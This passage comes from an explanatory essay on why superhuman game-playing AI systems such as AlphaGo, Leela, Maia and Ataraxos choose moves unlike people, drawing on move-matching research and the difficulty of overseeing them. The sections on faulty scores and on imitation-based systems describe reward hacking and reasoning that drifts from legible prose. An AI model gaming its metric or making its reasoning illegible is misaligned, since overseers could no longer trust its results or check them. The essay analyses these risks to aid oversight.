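# Why superhuman AI systems behave unlike people, and what this means for learning from them, working with them and overseeing them

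## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A superhuman AI system outperforms the best human experts at a given task, by that task's own measure of success. Chess programs reached that standard by 2005, and Go programs followed about a decade later. These systems often succeed by making choices that a skilled person would not. This matters to anyone who tries to learn from them, works with them or is responsible for their decisions.

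### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. The move people remember is the 37th of the second game, when AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun describes this as a way of containing an opponent's influence before it grows, but says no human professional would have chosen it at that moment. Players normally make a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it against one on the fourth, inviting Lee to take a deeper strip of territory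 along the side than players usually think it wise to concede.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The company cited only "our data", so the figure is an estimate of how people usually play, not the result of a survey of professionals. Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so a person can still play a move that is very unlikely by the standard of ordinary play.

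Professional commentators first took move 37 for a mistake, recalls Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive then and now, in *From games to biology and beyond*. A comment in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* describes how they suspected a misclick, were baffled, judged it a kind of move known to be bad, and finally accepted it with surprise. Opinion turned within hours. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that move 37, a shoulder hit, had made AlphaGo's unorthodox 15th move work, a move of a kind that professionals usually play much later. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who commentated in English, calling it "a beautiful, innovative game".

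It is less clear whether the move won the game. Hassabis now calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. On the day, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. There is better evidence that the move was sound. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a later and independent Go program. KataGo's preferred line was to insert one other exchange and then play the same move. The idea also had some human precedent. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread opened by emeraldemon, one player pointed out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had made comparably high moves in pursuit of the centre. Google DeepMind's claim that move 37 "upended centuries of traditional wisdom" is probably too strong.

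### The argument in steps

One startling move proves little by itself. The general argument for expecting more of them runs as follows.

1. Developers select a system for its score on a performance metric, the quantity that training is meant to maximise, such as games won.
2. The metric gives no credit for resembling people.
3. Many tasks offer routes to a high score that people do not take.
4. A superhuman system will therefore often act unlike people.
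5. Learning from a system, working with it and overseeing it all depend, to some degree, on anticipating or following what it does.
6. People who do any of these things with a superhuman system will therefore meet difficulties.

For board games, the first two premises come close to describing how developers build the programs, though AlphaGo is a partial exception because its training began with records of human games. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is an empirical claim about each task. If there were only one good way to do a task, the best people and the best machines would converge on it. Go evidently has more than one. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows a game in which AlphaGo put six stones along the second line from the edge, where according to a Go saying there is "only defeat", and still reached a winning position. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*,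 Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in 2015, also annotates games that the program played against itself, and has to assure readers that the 20th move of one game is not a misprint. DeepMind published both commentaries and presumably chose the games because they were surprising, so they show that other good ways to play exist but not how common they are.

The word "often" in step 4 therefore needs to be backed by measurements, and there is reason to expect mixed results. In many positions one move is plainly best, and every strong player finds it, human or not, while a weak program may miss it. Greater strength can thus make a program play more like people, and stronger versions of the chess program Stockfish do match human moves better than weakened ones. Only when a program is superhuman is there no stronger human player to judge its odd moves. A master can tell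 whether a beginner's odd move was a blunder or an inspiration, but nobody in the commentary room was strong enough to do that for move 37.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson wrote that algorithms approach problems very differently from people and so may be uninterpretable, hard to learn from, "or even dangerous for humans to follow". This concern motivated their study of chess and was not one of its findings. They thought the difference would not matter for some tasks once machines are better, since nobody needs to solve large systems of equations by hand. In other areas they expected people to stay involved because people and algorithms will share the work during a long transition, because regulations will require human oversight of important decisions, or because people enjoy the activity. Chess is their example of the last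 reason, since people played more than a billion games online in 2019 although programs had surpassed every human by 2005.

Step 5 faces a different objection, that someone who can check a result may not need to follow how the system reached it. A spectator can see who won a game of Go without understanding the moves. But the final result depends on hundreds of decisions, so a student can't tell from it which ones to copy. It also comes too late for a partner who must act in the middle of the task, or for an overseer who must approve a decision before its effects are known.

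### One chess position

The vocabulary of game-playing programs is easiest to learn from an example. Suppose both sides begin a chess game by advancing the king's pawn two squares. White then brings out a knight to f3, a bishop to c4 and the other knight to c3. Black moves the queen's pawn one square, puts a bishop on g4 and then carelessly pushes a pawn to g6. White can now take the pawn on e5 with the knight from f3, although that knight seems to have to stay where it is to shield White's queen from the bishop on g4. If Black's bishop captures the queen, White's bishop takes the pawn on f7 with check, the black king has only one square to move to, and the other knight gives checkmate. Chess players have known this trap since the eighteenth century.

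A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. In this chess position, a policy learned from beginners' games would put most of its probability on quiet moves, such as castling, and perhaps 2 per cent on a capture that appears to give away the queen.

A *value estimate* is a number for how good a position is, given either as a chance of winning or in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). A queen is usually counted as nine pawns. Just after Black takes the queen, White has lost nine pawns' worth of material and gained one, so counting material alone gives −800 centipawns.

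*Search* means working through possible future moves before choosing one. In its simplest form, the program assumes that each side will pick its own best move, and it applies the value estimate only where a line of play stops. If the search stops after two half-moves (one by each side), the knight's capture scores −800 and the program rejects it. If the search continues to five, it reaches the checkmate that follows when Black takes the queen, so the program assumes that Black will recapture the knight with a pawn instead. White's queen then takes the undefended bishop on g4, which leaves White a pawn ahead, and the program now rates the knight's capture as a good move, at +100. Limiting search depth is the usual way to weaken a chess program for human opponents, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues call such weakening *attenuation*.

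AlphaGo combined the three parts. One network supplied the policy, which cut down the number of moves to consider, and a second predicted the probability that a position would lead to a win (*How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, Scientific American). *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes how policy and value also shape the tree of moves that the search explores in later programs.

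In *self-play*, a system learns from games against copies of itself, without human examples. Training raises the probability of moves that lead to wins. A program that initially assigns the knight's capture a probability of 2 per cent will end up assigning it a far higher one, and it never needs the human rule of thumb to protect the queen.

*Ratings* put players on a common scale by their results. Under the Elo system, the best known, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. The system uses only game results. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that the program won all but one of 500 games against the leading Go programs of the day, which shows its strength but gives no information about its style.

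Three chess programs recur in the research. Stockfish dates from 2008, and the version that McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested combined a deep search with evaluation rules written by human experts. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. If the argument is right, AlphaZero and Leela should seem the most alien of the three, because they were given no human chess knowledge. Yet Microsoft Research recalls that the chess community was excited by how human Leela's play appeared. Learning without human examples therefore does not seem to determine how a program's play will look to people.

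The same position shows what "dangerous to follow" means. Suppose Black's last move had been knight to c6 instead of pawn to g6. A pupil who remembers only that White can let the queen be captured takes on e5 again. This time Black's knight recaptures and also guards the bishop on g4, so the pupil has lost a knight for a pawn. The original move was good because of what came after it, and a person who copies the move does not learn the calculation behind it.

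### Four meanings of "non-human-like"

A program may choose different actions from a person. The usual measure is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a model picks the move that the human player made. The comparison has to be made case by case because overall scores can mislead. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that a person and a system with similar accuracy on a task may make very different decisions where they disagree. For example, two examiners who each get 90 cases out of 100 right may both get the same ten wrong, or they may get twenty different cases wrong between them.

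The second possibility concerns errors, which superhuman programs do make. The University of Alberta thesis *Analyzing KataGo* tested KataGo against an exact solver in Go endgames whose perfect solutions are known, and the program succeeded in 90.8 per cent of the matches. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on a hard problem, lists large-scale fights and blind spots for unusual shapes as weaknesses of modern Go programs. Neither source compares these failures with those of human players on the same positions, so the failures are better evidence that strong programs make errors than that those errors are unlike human ones. Whether the errors differ still matters in practice, because people can guard against a colleague's familiar mistakes but don't have the same feel for a machine's.

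Internal concepts are harder to identify. A club player finds the queen sacrifice by thinking of a pin that does not hold, but a program might find the same move by enumerating possibilities, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a pin. An observer could not distinguish the two from behaviour alone. When Baker and Fan credit AlphaGo with a masterly use of "influence", they are describing its play in Go players' terms. The value network they describe evaluates the whole board, and we cannot tell from AlphaGo's moves whether that network contains anything like a player's idea of influence.

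Finally, people may be unable to follow the output. *Legibility* is the ease with which a competent person can follow and check a system's output. *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that, from the midway point of the second game in Seoul, AlphaGo estimated that it was winning, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Strangeness and illegibility often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The queen sacrifice surprises a beginner but takes only a minute to explain, while a mathematical proof might consist entirely of ordinary steps and still be too long for anyone to take in.

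### Better answers and faulty scores

An unfamiliar action with a high score may simply be a better answer. AlphaGo's training rewarded the probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the second game, its 167th move looked like a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. Human players tend to treat a large lead as insurance against their own later errors, and by that standard the move was careless. But the commentators were applying the wrong standard, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one under the rules of Go, and scoring well on AlphaGo's metric therefore meant doing what the task asks.

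If developers had instead rewarded a Go program for the number of stones it captured, it would have learned to chase captures at the expense of territory. Its score could have kept rising while it lost game after game. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a metric in a way its designers did not want. The first three premises of the argument apply to this program exactly as they do to AlphaGo, so they don't guarantee that a strategy people overlooked is a good one.

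In Go, anyone can tell that a program is chasing captures rather than wins by checking who won. Outside games, the metric usually stands in for something harder to measure, as when passing tests is taken to mean that a program works properly, or a reviewer's approval that an answer is true. A strange answer with a high score may then be good, or it may exploit a fault in the metric, and people can't tell which from the score. Another system trained on the same metric is little help, because it may have learned to exploit the same fault. KataGo's agreement with move 37 is evidence for the move only because Go players want to win. When the metric itself is in doubt, people need to check the answer against a measure that wasn't used in training, or understand the answer well enough to judge it themselves.

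## How optimising for a score pulls behaviour away from people

Training a system to maximise a metric can produce behaviour that no person would choose, even when the metric is sound, as winning is in Go. Four causes contribute to this. The system takes the action with the highest value, even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives. It lacks some of the limits that shaped human habits, it may learn without human examples, and it can search far enough ahead to find actions whose benefits appear only many moves later. The importance of each cause varies by task.

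### Small margins

Suppose a Go program gives one move a 52.0 per cent chance of winning and another 51.9 per cent. Professional players would probably split between the two, and many would choose whichever looked more familiar. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the first move every time, so its choice depends on a difference that no person could detect.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by self-play from the rules alone. For each move in training it ran 1,600 simulations, or trial lines of play from the current position, and counted how many began with each candidate move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the probability of playing move *a* as

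N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where N(a) is the number of simulations that began with *a*, the sum runs over all candidate moves *b*, and τ, the "temperature", controls how strongly the program favours the leading move. If 820 simulations began with one move and 780 with another, a temperature of 1 gives the leader a probability of 51 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100 per cent. DeepMind used the higher setting for the first 30 moves of each training game, to keep the games varied, and the lower one for the remaining moves and for tests of strength.

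The formula has no term for how odd a move looks. Libratus, a program that beat poker champions in 2017, also departed from custom by making "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which top players did not use at the time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this among 26 surprising cases from across machine learning. Another of its examples is an algorithm that proposed quantum optics experiments that looked impossible but that researchers later validated.

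Small margins also make disagreements hard to interpret. In a simple count of mismatches, a program's departure from the human move to gain a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as a departure to avoid losing. The count can therefore exaggerate how far people and programs differ on anything important.

### Habits that save effort

People have less than a million hours to learn, have brains of fixed capacity and cannot copy what they know into someone else's head. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that many traits we assume belong to intelligence in general are good ways of dealing with these limits on time, computation and communication.

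Griffiths's main example is the subgoal. A Go player might aim to secure a corner and then attack a weak group, because nobody can plan a whole game at once. A player with enough computation could plan to the end and wouldn't need subgoals. Griffiths thinks this is why Go experts have found some programs' play alien. They looked for the goal behind a move, when the only reason for it was a small expected advantage many steps later.

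The Rubik's cube is another example. Researchers have shown that any position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions form a huge lookup table with little structure to learn. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves but can be explained in a short booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred standard sequences and solve the cube in stages, such as completing one side first.

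*Resource-rational analysis* turns this idea into a calculation of which strategy has the highest expected result after subtracting what is lost by spending time and effort on thinking. Suppose a chess player has one minute left. A habitual move is worth 0.50, and 40 seconds of calculation would find a move worth 0.53, but losing those 40 seconds would lower the expected result by 0.05 later in the game. Calculating is then worth 0.48, so the player should make the habitual move. A program that finds the stronger move in a hundredth of a second should play it, because it loses almost no time.

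Griffiths offers an explanation, not a measurement, and it probably doesn't fit every human habit, because some habits are just customs that nobody has tested hard enough. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, says that professionals now study and play corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to favour over theirs. Limited calculation may explain why nobody had found those sequences earlier, but it can't explain why people kept to the old ones, since players evidently could use the new ones once they had seen them.

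Programs also have limits, which differ from people's. A ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole Go board, is one of the first things a beginner learns. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders surprisingly late in training, as Silver and colleagues report, after it had learned much that people find harder.

### Learning without human examples

The original AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves. It then trained through self-play, which adjusted the policy towards winning "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy" (Silver, 2016). AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

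To find out what human examples contribute, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves from an archive of amateur games. They tested how often each network's first choice matched the move a professional had played. They ran the same test on a larger self-play network, which had twice as many processing blocks and trained for 40 days.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
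|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues took these results to suggest that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

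The evidence for a different kind of strategy is weaker than that sentence suggests. Training on human games raised the rate of matching professionals' moves by only 5.3 percentage points, and a network that had never seen a human game still picked the professional's move about half the time. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained an earlier network that predicted expert moves in 55 per cent of positions, and they reported the same accuracy for a human player of 6 dan, a high rank. They used a different set of games, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one strong player often fails to predict another. However, the human-trained network in the 2017 experiment learned from amateurs. A network trained on professional games might have matched professionals more often, which would have widened the gap.

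The larger self-play network matched professionals more often than the smaller one, even though it belonged to a stronger program. The two networks differed in both size and length of training, so the experiment can't show which difference brought the larger one closer to people.

In the same paper's figures for predicting who would win professional games, the self-play network had the lower error, at 0.177 against 0.207 for the network trained on human games, although a sentence in the author manuscript states the opposite. If the figures are right, the network with no human training was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at judging who was ahead.

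AlphaGo Zero's openings also moved towards human play and then past it. During training, the program rediscovered several *joseki*, the corner sequences that professionals treat as standard. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common in professional games, but it later switched to a variation that professionals had not known. Self-play therefore doesn't lead away from people at every stage. After three hours, AlphaGo Zero was chasing captures, as human beginners do. Self-play causes more trouble in cooperative games, because copies of a system can settle on signals that no outside partner understands.

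### Merit that appears late

The match rates above describe AlphaGo Zero's network choosing moves without looking ahead. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 on their Elo scale, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. The full program, which also searched ahead, rated 5,185. Most of the superhuman margin thus came from search, and they did not test how often the program agreed with professionals when it searched.

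Search can promote a move that the policy considers unlikely. In each simulation, AlphaGo Zero follows the move with the highest sum of two quantities. One is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus for exploration,

c × P(a) × √(ΣN(b)) / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move, N(a) is again the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant. A move with a low P(a) begins with a small bonus. But while the program tries other moves, the total under the square root grows and N(a) stays the same, so the bonus rises until the neglected move gets a trial. If the positions that follow turn out well, its average value rises and more simulations go to it.

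A person does something similar when a strange idea keeps coming back to them, but they can follow only a few lines of play to any depth. If a move brings an advantage 20 turns later, and only when the opponent's best replies have all failed, a human player will usually give up on it long before looking that far ahead. The move seems pointless to a spectator until it takes effect.

Training then builds such discoveries into AlphaGo Zero's network. After each search, it raises the probability the network gives to the moves the search favoured, and the next search starts from the improved network. A move that once took hundreds of simulations to find can become the one the network ranks first before any search. Silver, in the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, describes the process as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on one another.

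### What a move is worth to the person who plays it

A move that depends on precise later play is valuable only to someone who can supply it. The *optimal-play value* of an action is the expected result if the best possible play follows. Its *human-play value* is the expected result if a person of given skill has to continue from it. If s′ is the situation in which the player must next choose, then

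Q\*(s, a) = max Q\*(s′, a′)

Q_h(s, a) = Σ π_h(a′ | s′) × Q_h(s′, a′)

where Q\* is the optimal-play value of action *a* in situation *s*, Q_h is the human-play value, and π_h is the person's policy, the probability that he or she will choose each possible continuation a′. The first line takes the best continuation, while the second averages over the continuations that the person might really choose. An average can't exceed the maximum, so against the same opponent the human-play value is never the higher of the two. The gap between them depends on how hard the later choices are, and that can reverse the order of two moves.

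Take a move A that is worth 0.60 with best play but needs five precise follow-ups. A person finds each of them 70 per cent of the time, and any failure leaves a position worth 0.20. The chance of finding all five is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the human-play value is

0.168 × 0.60 + 0.832 × 0.20 ≈ 0.27

Move B is worth only 0.55 with best play, but it needs a single follow-up that the person finds 90 per cent of the time, and failure leaves 0.40. Its human-play value is

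0.90 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54

A program that can play all the follow-ups should choose A, but the person should choose B. The person would lose about 0.27 by copying the program, far more than the 0.05 the program would lose by playing B. A becomes the better move for a person only if they find each of its follow-ups about 97 per cent of the time.

The example holds the opponent's play fixed. In a game between two people, the opponent may also make mistakes in a complicated position, so a player who understands the position better may still have good reason to choose A. A program's evaluation does not ordinarily include either person's chance of error. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate values from the winners of games it played against itself, so its estimate for a move is closer to the move's value for a player of its own strength than to its value for the person reading the estimate.

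### Ataraxos and the handling of risk

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in secret and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first program to surpass the best people at this game. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, it played 20 games in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

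Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself and no human games. Training reinforced the moves that led to wins, according to an Ars Technica report of October 2026 quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). A second network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program searches from positions consistent with those estimates.

In games with hidden information, a player who always bluffs in the same situation soon gets caught, so the best strategy is to vary one's play, choosing each option at the right frequency. Ataraxos therefore draws its move at random from a set of probabilities instead of always playing the most probable one. Sokota and colleagues point out that the right frequencies are hard to intuit, because changing how often a player chooses one option alters the value of others. A program and a person can therefore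 play very differently even when both vary their play.

People who played against Ataraxos or watched it noticed many differences from human play. It put valuable pieces near the front and the flag in a back corner more often than people do, although human players consider a flag there hard to defend. It used some familiar bluffs sparingly and made others that people consider far too risky. When behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players regard as rude. It was also more willing to accept a draw in the opening when playing on had a negative expected value, as happened in the 11th game against Niemeijer. A person might well play on in such a position out of pride or hope, which the expected-value calculation doesn't include.

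Gabriele Farina, one of the developers of Ataraxos, told reporters that the program calculates risk in a way people do not. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), he explains that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos does not overcorrect and so reveals less. This fits the idea that some human caution is an adaptation to human weaknesses, but the evidence is anecdotal. Sokota and colleagues collected players' impressions and did not count how often people and the program made each kind of choice in comparable positions.

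Their measurements of search are firmer and suggest that looking far ahead mattered less in Stratego than in Go. The move network alone had an Elo rating of 2,095, and searching 40 half-moves ahead raised it to 2,218. Searching only ten half-moves ahead gave 2,189, and the difference between the two depths was within the margin of error. Elo scales for different games are not directly comparable, and the authors warn that randomness narrows margins in Stratego. Still, a gain of 123 points is small beside the 2,130 that search added to AlphaGo Zero, so most of what seems strange about Ataraxos probably comes from its self-play training.

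One of their tests also shows that following value estimates too closely can weaken play. The search normally penalises straying far from the trained network's probabilities. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, well below that of the network without search. The search was exploiting peculiarities of the network it used to simulate both players, and these did not carry over to other opponents. A strange move may therefore have the highest estimated value only because the estimate is wrong.

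Ars Technica's report, as summarised in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI*, raises the possibility that such a system could one day help decision makers with problems with hidden information. The distinction between the two values would then matter outside games. Ataraxos evaluates a move by letting its own network play both sides from there. A decision maker who followed one bold recommendation from such a system and then continued alone would be in the same position as the person who played move A.

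### When one answer is best

AlphaGo Zero supports the objection that skilled people and machines converge when a task has one best answer. It rediscovered standard human sequences of moves without examples to copy, and its larger network matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did.

But a best answer shapes behaviour only when people or machines can find it. Every scrambled Rubik's cube has a shortest solution, and the fastest human solvers use a method that takes more than twice as many moves, because the short solutions are too hard to find or remember. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from heaps, a short calculation identifies a winning move whenever there is one. Yet Søren Riis, a computer scientist quoted by Queen Mary University of London, reports that AlphaZero-style self-play can produce a competitive Nim player that misses the optimal move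 in many positions.

Knowing the best answer also doesn't always make it the right one to use. In the worked example, a person who accepts that A has the higher optimal-play value should still play B. The objection therefore limits the argument to tasks where several answers are nearly equal, or where the best one is too difficult for people to find or carry out. Such cases are common in Go, chess and Stratego but very rare in simple arithmetic.

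### Systems that start by imitating people

The argument's second premise is false for the first stage of training language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. In that stage, they learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, most of it written by people, so the metric rewards resemblance to people. Dharna and colleagues describe how developers only later use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach specialised skills such as mathematics and coding.

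How far a model then moves from its starting point depends on what the later training rewards and how long it continues. Suppose the initial model uses an unusual but effective method 1 per cent of the time, and each round of training on results alone multiplies the odds of that method by 1.5. The model will use it about 7 per cent of the time after five rounds, 37 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after twenty. If the reward also depends on whether human raters like the answer, the use of unfamiliar methods may grow more slowly or not at all. When the reward depends only on the final answer, even the reasoning that the model writes out may drift from ordinary prose.

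AlphaGo drifted in the same way earlier, as it began by predicting human moves and went on to play move 37. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that starting with internet text has not stopped models from exploiting faulty rewards. But imitation still has a lasting effect, because training by trial and error can reinforce only what a system tries. If the initial model gives a method almost no probability, the system may never try it, however well it would have scored.

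## Measuring how far strong systems are from human behaviour

Chess offers the best data for measuring how far strong systems depart from human behaviour, because online sites record hundreds of millions of games move by move, the players range from beginners to the world champion, and programs are stronger than all of them.

### Counting matched moves

A program can get the same results as people without playing like them. Suppose a website weakens a chess program until it wins and loses equally often against people rated 1500. The program may do this by playing 20 flawless moves and then giving away a rook, while its opponents make small mistakes throughout. Move-matching accuracy compares individual decisions by measuring how often a program chooses the move a person played. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a more recent model of human play, calls it the standard measure for such models.

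For their 2020 study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues took games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525. They sorted the games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only those in which both players belonged to the same band. They then drew 10,000 test games from each band. They left out the fastest formats, in which players often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. They also dropped the first ten half-moves of each game, which players tend to know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

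No model could get close to 100 per cent on this test, because players choose different moves in the same position. If half of them castle, 30 per cent move a bishop and 20 per cent push a pawn, the best prediction is castling, which is right only half the time. Two players picked at random would choose the same move only 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The study doesn't report how often two people of equal rating agree, so its results show which programs come closest to people, but not whether a program differs from a person by more than people differ from one another.

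### Stockfish, Leela and Maia

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training. Leela's developers rank these versions on their own scale, which doesn't correspond to Lichess ratings. "Leela 1000" is an early, weak version and "Leela 3200" is a very strong one.

They also built a new engine, Maia, with the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, but trained it to predict the next human move instead of the winning one. They trained a separate Maia for each rating band on 12 million human games, and the same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

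| Version | Highest share of human moves matched | Rating band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Across all rating bands, the Stockfish versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves. Every version, including those meant to play like weak players, was more accurate at predicting stronger players. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with the players' ratings, and Leela 2700 matched about 40 per cent of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia model was most accurate near the band it was trained on, usually one band above, and less accurate for players rated further above or below. Maia's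 lowest score was 46 per cent, when the model trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. The best score of any Stockfish or Leela version was also 46 per cent.

### Weakening an engine does not make it human-like

McIlroy-Young and colleagues use the term *attenuation problem* for the uncertainty over whether weakening a strong system makes it behave more like people or less. The usual method of weakening chess engines doesn't make them more like people. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted people's moves better than weaker ones at almost every level of human skill. Even for 1100-rated players, the best version of Stockfish to use was the strongest, although it plays far better than they do. The contrast between strong and weak versions was sharper for Leela, which the researchers weakened by using versions from earlier in its training. Leela 2700 matched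 40 per cent of the moves of 1100-rated players, and Leela 1000 matched 26 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that a weakened engine misses some of the clearly best moves that people find. All the models matched people more often in positions that had a clearly best move. A weakened engine's mistakes probably also have different causes from a person's. An engine that looks two half-moves ahead will always reject the queen sacrifice from the first section, but it will never overlook an immediate capture. A club player may know the trap by heart and then leave a knight undefended on the next move.

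In these results, the relation between a system's strength and its resemblance to people was irregular, so a stronger system does not always resemble people less. Stockfish matched people more often at depth 1 than at depth 5, and between depths 11 and 15 its accuracy in matching them barely changed even though its playing strength rose considerably.

Chess engines trained to win play somewhat less like people than networks trained to imitate human moves. Maia 1900, an imitation network, matched 52.9 per cent of the moves of 1900-rated players, while the best engine trained to win matched 46.0 per cent. This seven-point gap is real but modest, and it might be different for masters, since most of the players were amateurs in fairly quick games. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues extended the test to players rated up to 2500, the strong engines began to catch up, though Maia 1900 stayed about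 five points ahead.

### Why looking ahead made Maia worse

Maia chooses its move without search. When its developers let it run ten simulations per move, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by five to ten percentage points, and adding more simulations made no further difference. Maia's network gives its top rank to the move people are most likely to play. Search shifts the choice towards moves that lead to the best positions, which corrects the human errors the model is supposed to reproduce.

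Giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves raised its accuracy at predicting human moves by about three percentage points. Apart from a few rules, such as the one on repeated positions, the best move in chess depends only on the current position, so an ideal player would have little use for this history. But people seem to carry on with plans they have already begun.

Search can still help predict the moves of people who calculate well. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined a recent version of Maia with Stockfish and trained a small additional model to adjust Maia's prediction of the human move using Stockfish's analysis. Accuracy on fast games by players rated above 3000, among the strongest on Lichess, rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Comparisons with versions that lacked the search information indicated that the gain came from search and not from extra training data. Carlson's system uses search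 as evidence about what a strong player might have seen, whereas in the 2020 experiment search could override the prediction of the human move.

### Engines also differ from one another

McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often each pair of models chose the same move. The Maia versions agreed with one another in 65 to 79 per cent of positions, although they were trained on games by players of very different skill. Leela 3200 is a very strong engine that was trained without human games. It agreed with Maia 1900, a model of good amateurs, in 63 per cent of positions, but with Stockfish at depth 15, another strong engine, in only 47 per cent.

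This helps to explain why chess players found Leela's style human, and it counts against the idea that all strong systems share a single machine style. The comparison may exaggerate the resemblance for two reasons. Leela and Maia have the same kind of neural network, which could make them favour similar moves. Maia also predicts the most popular move, without the quirks of individual players, which is probably why Leela 3200 agrees with Maia far more often than with the moves people actually made.

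### Predicting mistakes

A model's move-matching score comes mostly from predicting good moves, because they are easier to predict. In a second task in the same study, the model had to predict whether the next move would be a *blunder*, defined as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points according to Stockfish's evaluation. The test set held 9 million blunders and 9 million other moves, so guessing would be right half the time.

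A neural network given only the board position predicted with 67.7 per cent accuracy whether a player would blunder. Its accuracy rose to 71.7 per cent when it was also given the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and the evaluation of the position. For positions that many people had faced, a network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered.

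The board position alone therefore gives some information about when people will make mistakes, which affects how much a move is worth in human play. Networks built to predict blunders did so far better than Maia, so a model that predicts people's moves was not enough by itself.

### Image classifiers

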